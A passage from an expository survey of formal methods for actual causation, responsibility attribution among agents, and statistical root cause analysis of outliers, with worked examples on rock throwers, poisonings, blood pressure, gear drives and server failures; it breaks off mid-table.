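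In this version of the example, only one of I₁ and I₂ is risky, and the robot doesn't know which. The risky one is I₂, and the robot became vulnerable there. After sending its message and making the same three moves, the robot has to consider four histories, two for each location that might be risky. It then checks whether it is vulnerable, and afterwards whether I₂ is risky.

| What the robot has checked | Histories left | Was the move to I₁ a cause? | Was the move to I₂ a cause? |
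|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | Yes, if it is vulnerable | Unknown |
| It is vulnerable | 2 | Yes | Unknown |
| It is vulnerable and I₂ is risky | 1 | Yes, indirectly | Yes, as the primary cause |

The message and the last move can be ruled out as causes before any check. The first check shows that the move to I₁ was a cause, either because the robot became vulnerable there or because the move took it towards I₂. The second check shows which reason applies, because if I₂ is risky then I₁ is not.

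That check works only because the two locations can't both be risky. In the earlier tree both were, so no check of this kind at the end could distinguish becoming vulnerable at I₁ from becoming vulnerable at I₂. The robot would have had to check itself at I₁ before moving on. This gives designers a reason to record a system's state at intermediate points as well as the commands it carried out.

Khan and colleagues deal only with knowledge, which must be true, and leave belief to later work. Their account therefore doesn't cover an investigator who has mistakenly ruled out the real history. They contrast it with a 2015 proposal by Hana Chockler and others for legal cases, which assigns a probability to each causal setting that might be the real one. That proposal treats events as deterministic, but its probabilities would distinguish a likely possible cause from an unlikely one.

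### Several agents acting at once

The methods so far put one action after another, which is why the two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment were a problem in the previous section. In *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2025), all agents move at the same time at each step. Each agent chooses a move without knowing what the others are choosing, and the combination of moves determines the result.

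The method tests which moves mattered by replacing some of them with "wait", a move that has no effect. The aim is to find minimal sets of moves, which are enough to bring about the outcome but contain no smaller set that is also enough. The method then works backwards through the record in the same way, building chains of these sets.

In one version of the rock example, Billy has one large stone that can break the bottle by itself, and Suzy has two small stones that must both hit the bottle to break it.

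| Step | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Picks up her stones | Does something else |
| 1 | Throws | Picks up his stone |
| 2 | Does something else | Does something else |
| 3 | Throws, and the bottle breaks | Throws, and the bottle breaks |

One of the two complete chains consists of Suzy's three moves with her stones, and the other consists of Billy picking up his stone and throwing it. No chain contains both throws from step 3, because either throw was enough. By the same reasoning, each soldier's shot would be a cause through its own chain, whereas under Halpern's modified definition the shots are a single joint cause. If a candidate needs six votes and gets seven, there are seven minimal sets of six votes, and each vote belongs to six of them.

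A chain can also include actions by more than one agent. If the outcome to explain is that the bottle is broken and Suzy has thrown at least once, one chain runs through Suzy's first throw and Billy's only throw. If Suzy's second stone breaks the bottle a step before Billy throws, his throw isn't in any chain, so the account still handles preemption.

This approach would also let an environment's reaction be a cause. If the hacker is a second agent, neither the robot's move to I₂ nor the attack is enough without the other, so the minimal set contains both. The approach works less well for chance because a tossed coin has no outcome equivalent to doing nothing, whereas a hacker can wait.

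Karimian and colleagues assume that everyone can see the full state of the game and all past moves. Their account therefore doesn't need the concepts of certain and possible causes, but it also can't be applied unchanged when part of the record is missing.

### Who could have prevented the outcome

Someone can be responsible for an outcome without having done anything to bring it about. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance distinguish two kinds of responsibility in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (2026). The members of a group are causally responsible if each of them made a move other than "wait" in the same complete chain. The group is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome by following a different strategy while everyone else's strategies stayed the same. A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's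 move in every situation.

They illustrate this with an attempted murder. Two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink. A waiter serves it at the next step. If the waiter did not, the second killer would serve it one step later. A guard could intervene but does nothing.

| | Causally responsible | Passively responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes |
| Waiter | Yes | No |
| Guard | No | Yes |

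The killers are responsible in both senses. Each could also have prevented the attempt alone by holding back half of the poison. The waiter served the drink but couldn't have prevented the attempt, and the guard could have prevented it but did nothing to bring it about.

The second killer's plan to serve the drink clears the waiter. Without that plan, the same waiter, still unaware of the poison, would be responsible in both senses. Karimian and colleagues find the result consistent with the waiter being an innocent bystander, but the waiter seems innocent because of not knowing about the poison, and the model doesn't represent what anyone knows.

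The record also doesn't contain the plan. The waiter served the drink first, so the second killer had no occasion to act, and the recorded moves are also consistent with a killer who had no such plan. The investigator faces the same difficulty as with an unseen reaction, except that the missing fact is what someone would have done.

One response is to allow for any strategy that fits the record. Karimian and colleagues build on single-agent definitions from *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025). Under the weaker definition, an agent is responsible if some strategy of the environment fits what happened and the agent could have avoided the outcome against that strategy. If we treat everyone else as the waiter's environment, the waiter is responsible, because the record fits a second killer who would not have served the drink. This definition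 resembles that of a possible cause and shares its weakness of giving a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one.

Others ask whether an agent could have guaranteed a different outcome. Shi (2024), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, describes a prisoner who goes free only if both a governor and a board support his release. If the board decides first and supports release, a governor who then refuses is responsible for keeping the prisoner in prison. If the governor decides first and refuses, he is not responsible, because the board might have refused anyway. Under Karimian and colleagues' definition, the governor would still be passively responsible in the second case if the board's strategy was to support release.

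In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) aim to give each member of a group a fair numerical share of responsibility, which Karimian and colleagues don't do. They study games where agents move at the same time and chance affects what happens next. Fixing every agent's strategy, like fixing a scheduler, gives the outcome a probability, which can be used to calculate each agent's share.

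### When the outcome builds up over time

An action may also start a process that produces the outcome only later, after other, irrelevant actions. In an example from Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, the core of a nuclear plant heats up by 35 degrees a second if a coolant pipe has ruptured, 55 if the cooling system has failed and 100 if both have happened. The outcome to explain is that the core reached 1,000 degrees.

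| Second | Event | Core temperature | Degrees per second afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The pipe ruptures | −50 | 35 |
| 15 | The cooling system fails | 300 | 100 |
| 20 | Someone measures the radiation | 800 | 100 |
| 26 | Someone repairs the pipe | 1,400 | 55 |

The temperature passes 1,000 degrees at second 22. The last action before that is the radiation measurement, which doesn't affect the temperature. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles therefore look for the condition that is driving the temperature when it crosses the threshold. Here, that condition is the combination of both faults. The primary cause is the failure of the cooling system, because that action completed the combination.

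The rupture is not a primary cause, even though it had already raised the temperature by 350 degrees and contributed to the heating afterwards. If the two faults had happened in the opposite order, the rupture would have been the primary cause. Under the earlier rule for indirect causes, the rupture would count as a step towards the combination of faults, but for continuous quantities Khan, Mehmood and Zilles define only primary causes.

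When change is continuous, a backup can also come before the cause. Without the cooling failure, the core would have reached only 685 degrees by the time of the repair, so the cooling failure passes the ordinary but-for test. But if the repair had come at second 36, the rupture alone would have taken the core past 1,000 degrees at second 35, and removing the cooling failure would only have delayed the outcome. The modified test described earlier may therefore have to remove events from before the primary cause as well as after it.

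## What makes one cause the root cause

Most of the definitions covered so far can give several causes for one outcome. Someone who wants to stop the outcome from recurring also needs to know where the causal path to it began. *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (2022) traces root causes to the noise terms in a structural causal model. Lu and colleagues overlook that paper when they say that no earlier work had formally defined a root cause for an individual case. Their approach is based on what would have happened to the same individual under other conditions.

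### Causes, root nodes and root causes

Suppose an unhealthy diet can lead to heart disease, and heart disease can lead to high blood pressure. In a causal graph of these effects, diet is a root node, meaning no arrow points to it. Some methods of root cause analysis build such a graph from data and treat its root nodes as root causes. But the graph describes a population, and diet may have made no difference to a particular patient.

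Measures designed for individuals tend to favour proximate causes instead. One of them, the posterior total causal effect, extends the probability of necessity to several possible causes. For a patient with a risk factor and high blood pressure, it is the probability that their blood pressure would have been normal without that factor, given everything known about them. If diet affects blood pressure only through heart disease, it cannot score higher than heart disease, because a better diet would have helped only if it had prevented the heart disease and if preventing it would have kept the blood pressure normal.

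Not everyone would call this a fault. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) supports the legal theorist Michael Moore's view that causation can weaken along a chain, so the start of a long chain can be a weak cause of the final outcome. In one court case, a lit match ignited a cask of rum and the ship carrying it burned. The insurer lost a large sum, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The insurer's loss seems more of a cause of his death than the match does, because fewer unusual conditions had to hold for the loss to lead to his death.

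### Why tracing causes back can fail

It might seem enough to find the proximate cause, then its cause, and so on until nothing lies further upstream. Lu and colleagues give a counterexample with two equations:

Y = X₁ or X₂

X₂ = 1 − X₁.

A building has a backup generator. X₁ is 1 when the mains supply works, X₂ is 1 when the generator runs, and Y is 1 when the lights are on. A power cut makes the generator run, and the lights would go out if someone stopped the generator during the cut. But the power cut is not a cause of the lights being on, because they would have been on without it.

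Halpern and Pearl reach the same conclusion with a medical example. Billy has a nonfatal disease, and one dose of the medicine is harmless but two doses kill. A doctor treats him on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor does not, and Billy survives. Monday's treatment causes Tuesday's doctor to withhold the second dose, and withholding it is a cause of Billy's survival. But Billy would also have survived without Monday's treatment.

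Causation is transitive if a cause of a cause is always a cause. Lewis defines causation by chains of dependence, which makes it transitive, so on his account the power cut does cause the lights to be on. The philosopher Ned Hall suggested that people have two concepts of causation, dependence and production. Production, in which one event helps to bring about another, is transitive, but dependence is not. Lu and colleagues use dependence, so they can't find a root cause just by following a chain backwards.

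Following the chain works if the first factor can affect the outcome only through the second. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009) proves this for its own definition of cause. Diet, blood pressure and heart disease form such a chain. The power cut and the lights do not, because the power cut affects the lights in two ways that cancel out.

### A definition for one individual

Lu and colleagues call a variable or set of variables V a root cause of an outcome W for a particular individual if it meets two conditions.

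- Cause: some change to V would change W.
- Root: no change to any other variables would change W by way of V.

To test the root condition, we imagine setting the other variables to some values u and write V_u for the value V would then take. We then set V to V_u, leaving the other variables as they actually were, and find the resulting value of W. The condition requires this value to be the same for every choice of u. If V is a single yes-or-no variable that affects the outcome, the condition means that nothing upstream could have changed V.

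Consider four patients who all have an unhealthy diet, heart disease and high blood pressure.

| Would a change of diet change the heart disease? | Would a change in the heart disease change the blood pressure? | Root cause of the high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None of the listed factors |
| Yes | No | None of the listed factors |
| No | Yes | Heart disease |
| Yes | Yes | Diet |

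The patients' records are identical, so a doctor can't tell from them which type a patient is. The graph is also the same for all four. In the last row, heart disease is a cause of the high blood pressure but not a root cause, because a better diet would have prevented it.

In the generator example, the mains supply meets the root condition but is not a cause of the lights being on. During a power cut, the generator is a cause but fails the root condition, because restoring the mains would stop it. The two together are a root cause, because cutting off both would put the lights out and nothing in the model is upstream of them.

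The definition also shares a weakness with the but-for test. When Suzy's rock shatters the bottle just before Billy's would have, neither throw is a root cause by itself, because the bottle would have shattered without it. Only the two throws together meet the conditions, even though Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

### The probability of root cause

Since nobody can observe which type a patient is, Lu and colleagues define the probability of root cause as the probability, given the evidence, that a candidate meets both conditions. To calculate it, they make three assumptions and need to know the order in which the variables can affect each other, but not the full graph.

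- Monotonicity: no risk factor ever protects anyone from a later condition.
- No confounding: how people would respond to the risk factors is unrelated to which ones they have.
- Cross-world independence: how a patient's heart would respond to diet reveals nothing about how the patient's blood pressure would respond to heart disease. A genetic weakness that affected both responses would violate this.

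The main example is a patient with high blood pressure and five other recorded conditions: inactivity, an unhealthy diet, heartburn, heart disease and chest pain.

| Candidate | Probability of being a cause | Probability of root cause |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.7222 | 0.2407 |
| Inactivity | 0.3444 | 0.3444 |
| Unhealthy diet | 0.1926 | 0.1926 |
| Inactivity and diet together | 0.5370 | 0.5370 |
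| Heartburn | 0 | 0 |
| Chest pain | 0 | 0 |
| No root cause among the listed variables | – | 0.2222 |

The middle column gives the posterior total causal effect. Heartburn and chest pain score 0 because neither affects blood pressure, however often they occur with it.

*Causal Attribution Analysis for Continuous Outcomes* uses the same network and gives the figures behind the first score. Among inactive patients, 90% of those with heart disease have high blood pressure, compared with 25% of those without it. Under monotonicity, the probability that this patient's blood pressure would have been normal without heart disease is

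1 − 0.25/0.9 = 0.7222.

For a single variable that is present, Lu and colleagues then have a simple formula:

probability of root cause = probability of being a cause × P(variable present | no earlier risk factors) / P(variable present | the patient's actual earlier risk factors).

The fraction is the probability that this patient would have had heart disease even with none of the earlier risk factors. The two scores imply that it is 1/3, so heart disease is three times as common in people with all the earlier risk factors as in people with none. This gives

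0.7222 × 1/3 = 0.2407.

In the other two-thirds of such patients, an upstream cause accounts for the heart disease. Inactivity and diet have no upstream causes in the model, so their scores stay the same.

Lu and colleagues emphasise that inactivity and diet together have the highest score in their table. But when a set has nothing upstream, adding a variable cannot lower its score if the larger set also has nothing upstream. All five conditions together would score 0.78, because the only other possibility is that no listed variable is a root cause. The Halpern–Pearl definition has a condition that removes unnecessary parts of a cause, which Lu and colleagues' definition lacks. Comparing single factors is fairer, and it ranks inactivity first and heart disease second.

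A patient can have several root causes, or only a joint one, so the scores are not shares of responsibility either. The scores for heart disease, for inactivity and diet together, and for no root cause add up to 1 only because of the particular rates in this example.

The evidence can also change the ranking. If the doctor knows only that the patient has high blood pressure, heart disease becomes the most likely single root cause, with a probability of 0.30, compared with 0.18 for diet and 0.14 for inactivity. The probability that none of the listed variables is a root cause rises to 0.37.

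### Without monotonicity

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity is a strong assumption that data generally cannot confirm. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) shows how much depends on this assumption when every variable is known. In one example, a first event can lead to a second, which can lead to a bad outcome, and all three have occurred. The probability that removing the first event would have prevented the outcome is 0.375 with monotonicity, but could be anything from 0.375 to 1 without it.

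They prove that when every recorded variable is present, monotonicity always gives the lowest possible probability of being a cause. For heart disease, their bounds are 0.72 and 0.83. The 1/3 in the root cause formula, by contrast, is the highest possible probability that the patient would have had heart disease whatever the earlier risk factors. The true figure may be lower if good habits can bring on heart disease in some people. The probability that heart disease is a root cause is therefore at most 0.28 and might be well below 0.24. So without monotonicity, heart disease can be more likely to be a cause but less likely to be the root cause.

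### What "no root cause" means

The score of 0.2222 for no root cause is the probability that the patient would have had high blood pressure even without any of the listed conditions. Among active people without heart disease, 20% have high blood pressure, compared with 90% of people like this patient. Under monotonicity, the probability is therefore 0.2/0.9.

Lu and colleagues describe such an outcome as caused by itself or by factors that the model leaves out. The investigator should keep looking if the model omits a factor such as kidney disease, but there is nothing more to find if real chance decided the outcome. The score does not distinguish between these cases, and Watson and Beckers showed that even perfect experimental data may not.

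The same problem arises in a gear drive that Lu and colleagues also model, with five components grouped into two subsystems. When the drive fails and nothing else is known, one subsystem has a 0.71 probability of being a cause but only a 0.06 probability of being a root cause, since its failure usually results from a faulty component. The most likely single root cause is a component with a probability of 0.46. But if an inspection finds that component and one other in working order, the probability that none of the listed parts is the root cause rises from 0.20 to 0.59. It then makes more sense to check whether the list is missing a cause than to blame the remaining part with the highest probability.

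The root cause also depends on which variables someone chose to include in the model, because it is the start of the path among those variables. If a gene that causes heart disease were added, heart disease would stop being a root cause in patients whose disease depended on that gene. Diet is at the start of the path only because the model leaves out income, upbringing and other things that shape what people eat.

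### If individual outcomes are chancy

The four patient types assume that each patient has a fixed response to a change in diet or heart disease. A patient who has only some chance of heart disease with a better diet may belong to none of the four types. Bynum and colleagues note that the probabilities of causation then need new or extended definitions, and this includes the probability of root cause.

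In *Russian roulette* (2024), Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest a way to keep the old definition. They point out that we can rewrite any model with chancy potential outcomes as a distribution over fixed ones, as if someone had drawn in advance what would happen to each patient in every scenario. Each patient then has a type again, and we can apply both of the definition's conditions. But the answer depends on how the draws for different scenarios are related, and the chances within each scenario do not determine that.

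Beckers argues that the draws must be independent if the model includes everything that affects the outcome. Oddly, this can let factors with hardly any effect on heart disease almost always prevent it from being a root cause. Suppose three yes-or-no habits influence heart disease so weakly that its chance is about 50% under all eight combinations of habits. With fixed responses and monotonicity, almost everyone who has heart disease would have had it whatever their habits, so it nearly always meets the root condition. With independent draws, it meets the condition only if the draws for the other seven combinations also give heart disease, which has a probability of about 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128.

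So the definition can still be applied when there is real chance, but its results are no longer useful. It would be better to compare probabilities, as definitions based on raising the probability of an outcome do. *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (2023) similarly compares a patient's probability of disease with the average probability the patient would have if the noise term behind some factor varied as it does in the population. If the patient's actual probability is higher, that factor is a root cause. This comparison does not require a fixed fact about whether the disease would have occurred. The definition also needs no separate condition for being a root, because each root lies in a noise term, which nothing in the model causes. A patient can have several root causes.

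### The most useful place to intervene

Another approach is to look for the factor whose removal would do the most good. *Prospective and retrospective causal inferences based on the potential outcome framework* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) discusses a method of diagnosing a patient by finding the disease whose absence would have left them with the fewest symptoms.

In their example, disease A can cause both disease B and a symptom, but B does not cause the symptom. Among patients with the symptom, 58% have B and 45% have A. A doctor who diagnoses B will be right more often about which disease is present, but treating B will not relieve the symptom. Geng and colleagues' method chooses A.

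For the patient with high blood pressure, this approach favours heart disease over inactivity and diet. Without heart disease, the patient's blood pressure would have been normal with a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.54 for someone who had been active and eaten well. This is awkward for Lu and colleagues, who look for root causes partly because they think addressing the upstream factor resolves the problem most effectively. They argue that the problem may return if only the heart disease is treated. That is plausible, but their model has no variables for what happens later, so the probability of root cause does not measure that risk.

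Both approaches use what would have happened in the past to predict what a change will do now. This requires the assumption, stated by Geng and colleagues, that removing a cause now has the same effect as its absence would have had before. The assumption holds for a light switch, but not for a man who died after drinking poison. He would have lived if he had not drunk it, but removing the poison now will not revive him. Similarly, a better diet might have prevented a patient's heart disease even if it cannot reverse it.

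Trials can test which intervention is most useful, even when individual outcomes depend on chance. But the answer depends on the treatments available. If someone invented a cure for heart disease next year, the best place to intervene could change for patients like this one, even though the causes of their high blood pressure would be the same. Choosing the most useful intervention is therefore better for deciding what to repair than for explaining what happened.

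### Failures without a single root

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook calls attributing an accident to a root cause "fundamentally wrong". He argues that serious failures in complex systems require several faults, each necessary but not enough by itself, and that singling one out reflects a social need for blame. The 2012 blog post *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* adds that the contributing conditions are often part of the ordinary pursuit of success. NASA's wish to keep two companies able to carry crews, which investigators named as a root cause of the Starliner mishap, fits this description.

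Cook's argument is strong against anyone who insists on exactly one root cause, but Lu and colleagues allow several. If two independent faults were both needed for a failure, each of them is a root cause under their definition, and so is the pair. Their definition also distinguishes faults that arose independently from faults that led to one another, which Cook's description does not. In the hospital mix-up with 17 errors, repairing the home-made scheduling system might have prevented some of the other errors, whereas an unrelated error would have needed its own repair.

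Cook's description also fits deterministic failures better than probabilistic ones. If several faults are jointly sufficient, the accident must happen whenever they occur together. But when the process is not deterministic, the same faults might coincide on many days without harming anyone. A fault may not be necessary either, since a backup cause or another chance event could have led to the same accident.

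## Root cause methods for rare events and failures, and their limits

An engineer investigating a failure often has a long record of normal operation and a single abnormal reading. Most current statistical methods use the record to check whether each component behaved as usual given its upstream inputs, and identify the one that did not as the root cause.

Picking the variable with the most extreme reading is a poor way to find the root cause, as Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019) show in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*. Suppose Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One day X is 2 and N is 1, so Y is 3. Y's standard deviation is √2, so Y is 2.1 standard deviations from its mean, slightly more than X's 2. But when X is 2, Y is 3 or more 16% of the time. Y's value is not unusual given X, so X is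 the better candidate for the root cause.

### Sharing the credit among noise terms

*Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a four-step method. The method needs the causal graph and an equation with a noise term for each variable.

1. Score how rare the outcome is. The score is S(x) = −log P(τ(X) ≥ τ(x)), where τ measures extremeness, for example as distance from the average. With natural logarithms, a one-in-a-thousand outcome scores 6.9.
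2. Recover the noise terms. If noise simply adds to the effect of a variable's direct causes, subtracting that effect from the observed value leaves the noise.
3. Replace some noise values with random draws from their normal range, keep the rest, and calculate the probability of an outcome at least as extreme as the actual one. A noise term contributed a lot if randomising it makes such an outcome much less likely.
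4. Average over all orders of randomising, because a term's contribution depends on which others have already been randomised. The average is called a Shapley value, after a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

In symbols, the contribution of term j after a set I of other terms is

log [P(extreme outcome, I randomised) / P(extreme outcome, I and j randomised)].

To apply this to the example above, we count Y ≥ 3 as the extreme outcome. X has no direct causes, so its noise term is X itself.

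| Randomised | Probability that Y ≥ 3 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| X | 0.023 |
| N | 0.159 |
| X and N | 0.017 |

If we randomise X first, X contributes 3.78 and N contributes 0.29. If we randomise N first, N contributes 1.84 and X contributes 2.24. The averages are 3.01 for X and 1.07 for N, which add up to the outcome's score of 4.08. X therefore gets 74% of the credit, although its share is 93% when we randomise X first and 55% when we randomise N first.

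Budhathoki and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary shopping website that responded very slowly to one customer. All four of its services were slow. The method gives 58% of the credit to the web service and 40% to the database, but only 1% each to the shipping and buying services, whose delays mostly came from elsewhere.

If an outcome requires several independent conditions at once, each condition contributes −log of its probability, regardless of the order in which the conditions are considered, so the rarest condition gets the most credit. Budhathoki and colleagues conclude that only rare events can explain a rare event, so something that happens every week can't explain a sharp, unexpected fall in the Dow Jones index.

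The method can also, surprisingly, give equal credit to a strong cause and a weak one. If X affects Y a hundred times as strongly as N does, and both are two standard deviations above average, each gets half the credit. The method counts only outcomes at least as extreme as the actual one, so any shortfall, however small, counts as avoiding the outcome. A random draw of X is as likely to fall below its actual value as a random draw of N is. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the strength of an effect makes no difference. They say the problem fades quickly as the number of variables grows, and that counting slightly smaller outcomes as the same event would also help.

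They tested the method on 1,000 random causal graphs with linear equations, producing 10,000 outliers with one to five known root causes each. It ranked the root causes better than a simple ranking by extremeness. Its accuracy fell when they deleted 10%, 20% and 40% of the arrows from the graph, but it never did worse than the simple ranking. They warn against generalising from this, because the method could fail badly if the equations had the wrong form.

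They also studied four days of extreme flow in March 2019 at a river station in England, just below where three rivers meet. They defined the noise at that station as its flow minus the flows upstream. The method attributed the extreme flow almost entirely to the upstream flows. That result is sensible, but the test was not demanding, because the equation did little more than add the upstream flows together.

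Averaging over every order becomes slow in large systems, since 20 variables have more than two quintillion orders. Budhathoki and colleagues suggest averaging over a sample of them instead. In *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) avoid using orders by adding up how the outlier score changes along paths between the outlier and normal data.

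### When nobody can recover the noise

Subtraction works only if the noise adds to the effect of the direct causes. When the outcome is yes or no, each noise value instead corresponds to a rule that gives the outcome for every value of the cause. In the drug trial, these rules correspond to the four kinds of patient. A treated patient who recovered might be someone who always recovers or someone who recovers only with the drug. We cannot tell which from her record, so we cannot determine her noise term, even if we know exactly how common each rule is.

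A different problem arises when nobody knows the equations, because different equations can produce the same data. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues, 2024) gives an example similar to Pearl's coin bet, in which the bookmaker may either compare the bet with the coin or ignore the bet. Both rules produce the same data, but the bet affects the result only under the first. A method that attributes outcomes to noise terms would have to assume one of the rules.

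Budhathoki and colleagues usually assume additive noise, which often makes it possible to recover the noise values behind continuous measurements such as delays. But an improbable noise value can mean either that the mechanism broke or that it worked normally and produced a rare result by chance. The method treats these cases alike, although only a broken mechanism needs repair.

### Explanation scores and causal pathways

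Some of the orders in the Shapley average can be computed without knowing the noise terms. In the example of X and N, randomising N while keeping X at 2 gives the usual distribution of Y when X is 2, which an engineer can estimate from past records. Randomising X while keeping N at 1 does require knowing N. Okati and colleagues avoid counterfactuals by always randomising downstream terms first, which gives X 55% of the credit instead of 74%.

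In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) study changes in business measures such as revenue and give another reason to prefer a single order. They argue that when the variables have only one possible causal order, Shapley values average over orders that could never occur. In their simulations, this averaging distorted the size of the contributions even when the graph was correct.

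Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, use only the probabilities of events under interventions. They build on an explanation score from earlier work:

explanation score = 1 − log P(outcome | do(cause)) / log P(outcome).

The score is 1 if bringing about the cause makes the outcome certain, 0 if it leaves the outcome's probability unchanged, and negative if it makes the outcome less likely. For a whole pathway, the numerator is instead the log probability that every event on the pathway happens once someone has brought about the root causes.

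Their main example is a chain of four events, each of which can happen only if the one before it has happened. The fourth is the outcome.

| Event | Probability given the event before | Share of the total surprise |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/1,000 | 3/8 |
| Second | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1/1,000 | 3/8 |
| Fourth | 1/100 | 2/8 |

The outcome has a probability of 1 in 100 million. If we name the first and third events as root causes, the only improbable step left is the last one, so the score is

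1 − log(1/100) / log(1/100,000,000) = 1 − 2/8 = 3/4.

Adding the fourth event to the root causes raises the score to 1, but then the outcome is part of its own explanation. Haghighat and Janzing prefer explanations with few root causes, and they consider a step with probability 1/100 only moderately surprising for such a rare outcome.

The third event counts as a root cause even though it could not have happened without the first. Lu and colleagues require that nothing upstream could have prevented a root cause, so only the first event would count under their definition. An engineer might prefer Haghighat and Janzing's answer, since two mechanisms behaved unexpectedly and both may need attention. But the first event counts only because the pathway score requires an explanation of every event on the path. If someone brings about the third event directly, the outcome has a probability of 1/100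 whether or not the first occurs.

An event can also be a root cause without being rare. Suppose a tank is empty half the time. Its heater is always on when the tank is full. When the tank is empty, a safety switch turns the heater off, but the switch fails one time in a thousand. The heater burns out if it is on while the tank is empty. An empty tank and a running heater are both common, so a search for extreme readings would miss both. But turning the heater on regardless of the tank raises the probability of a burnout from 1/2,000 to 1/2, which gives the heater a score of 0.91. This follows the structure of one of Haghighat and Janzing's examples, in which the pathway has to include the ordinary event, here the empty tank, as context.

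The score can also reveal a weak step in a verbal explanation. Haghighat and Janzing asked a language model to invent a causal account of how a man became homeless. It described schizophrenia leading to lost jobs, then eviction, then a lack of family support, and then long-term homelessness. In separate conversations, the model estimated the probabilities of these four steps at 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2, and the background rate of long-term homelessness at 0.0005. The score was only 0.29, mainly because eviction does little to explain why the man had no family to help him. A direct link from his illness to his family's estrangement would make the account stronger. They stress that a high score would not have shown the explanation to be true.

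### Whether counterfactuals are needed

Haghighat and Janzing avoid counterfactuals because they want explanations that people can test and that apply to many cases. In their example, an outcome requires both X and a second event N, which is much rarer than X. When the outcome has happened, it would not have happened without X. But in nearly every other case X makes no difference, because N is absent.

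Suppose a fire requires both a power surge, with a probability of 1/100, and an independent crack in a cable, with a probability of one in a million. The surge scores 1/4 and the crack 3/4. These scores might help someone decide which to study first. But both were necessary for this fire, so each has a probability of necessity of 1. An insurer can't use the surge's low score to determine whether the fire would have happened without the surge.

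Rarity does bring the two approaches closer together. Haghighat and Janzing prove that if there is no confounding and the cause never makes the outcome less likely,

probability of necessity ≥ 1 − P(outcome)^(explanation score).

In the fire example, this gives a probability of at least 99% that the surge was necessary for the fire. A rare outcome is unlikely to have happened another way, so an event that makes it much more likely was probably necessary. In the drug trial, half of the untreated patients recover anyway, so the data only show that the probability is at least 29%. Interventional probabilities are therefore a better substitute for counterfactuals in engineering failures than in common illnesses.

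They are still not a complete substitute, because the scores don't use everything the investigator has observed. To fill in the structure of another of Haghighat and Janzing's examples, we can suppose that a lightning strike, a one-in-a-billion event, has a 1/100 chance of causing a power surge, and that nothing else can cause one. A surge always crashes a server, which also crashes on 1% of days for unrelated reasons. One day there is a strike, a surge and a crash. The pathway from the strike scores about 0, since strikes lead to a surge and crash only 1% of the time and crashes are about that common anyway. But the investigator knows the surge happened. Without the strike there would have been no surge, and the server would have had only a 1% chance of crashing, for an unrelated reason. The strike was therefore necessary for the crash with a probability of 99%.

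Haghighat and Janzing do not deny that counterfactuals matter for understanding single events. Their reasons support using interventional scores to find explanations that carry over to other cases, but identifying what caused this crash still requires a counterfactual, or at least a probability that takes the surge into account.

### When the causal graph is unknown

Few engineers have a complete causal graph of a large system. Without one, the simplest method is to blame the component with the highest anomaly score. Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025), in the published version of Okati and colleagues' paper, show that this is reasonable if there is one root cause and the graph is a polytree, meaning it has no loops even if we ignore the arrows' directions. In such graphs, a weak anomaly is unlikely to cause a much stronger one. The underlying bound comes from the definition of the score.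 Among cases where one variable scores at least c, the probability that another scores at least c + δ is at most e^−δ, or about 5% when δ is 3.

The guarantee can fail if a third variable affects both the root cause and the outcome. Suppose the flow into a tank varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 litres a minute, and a pump normally keeps the outflow within about 1 litre a minute of the inflow. One day the pump falls 10 litres a minute short. The outflow looks ordinary, because it often varies by that much. But the water level rises ten times as fast as it usually changes, so it looks like the root cause. With the graph, an engineer can compare the outflow with the inflow and find the fault in the pump.

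*Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) combines two anomaly scores for each component to reduce reliance on a single score. The paper proves that the root cause ranks first if both of its scores exceed a threshold and the internal scores of all other components stay below it. The method still assumes that the faulty component looks unusual, but the pump's outflow did not.

Outliers can also help test a proposed graph. If a variable is far more anomalous than its direct causes in the graph, either it is a root cause or the graph is wrong. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) adds up these excesses over the variables assumed not to be root causes and calculates how often a total that large would occur if the graph were correct. The version that needs only each variable's own anomaly score again assumes a polytree.

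### Feedback loops

The methods described so far assume that no variable affects itself through others. Real systems violate this assumption, for example when one service retries its request after another service fails. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) presents a method that allows such loops and doesn't require a known graph. The method assumes that the relationships between variables are linear and stay the same during the failure, except for a disturbance added at each root cause.

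One method multiplies the abnormal readings by the inverse of the normal data's covariance matrix, which records how the variables usually vary together. This removes the part of the disturbance that spread downstream. Only the root causes and their direct causes should then remain extreme. A second check removes variables whose original readings were normal.

Suppose X₁ affects X₂ and the two have a correlation of 0.8. If we ignore ordinary variation, a disturbance of 5 standard deviations gives the following values.

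| Where the disturbance starts | Original readings (X₁, X₂) | After the calculation (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|
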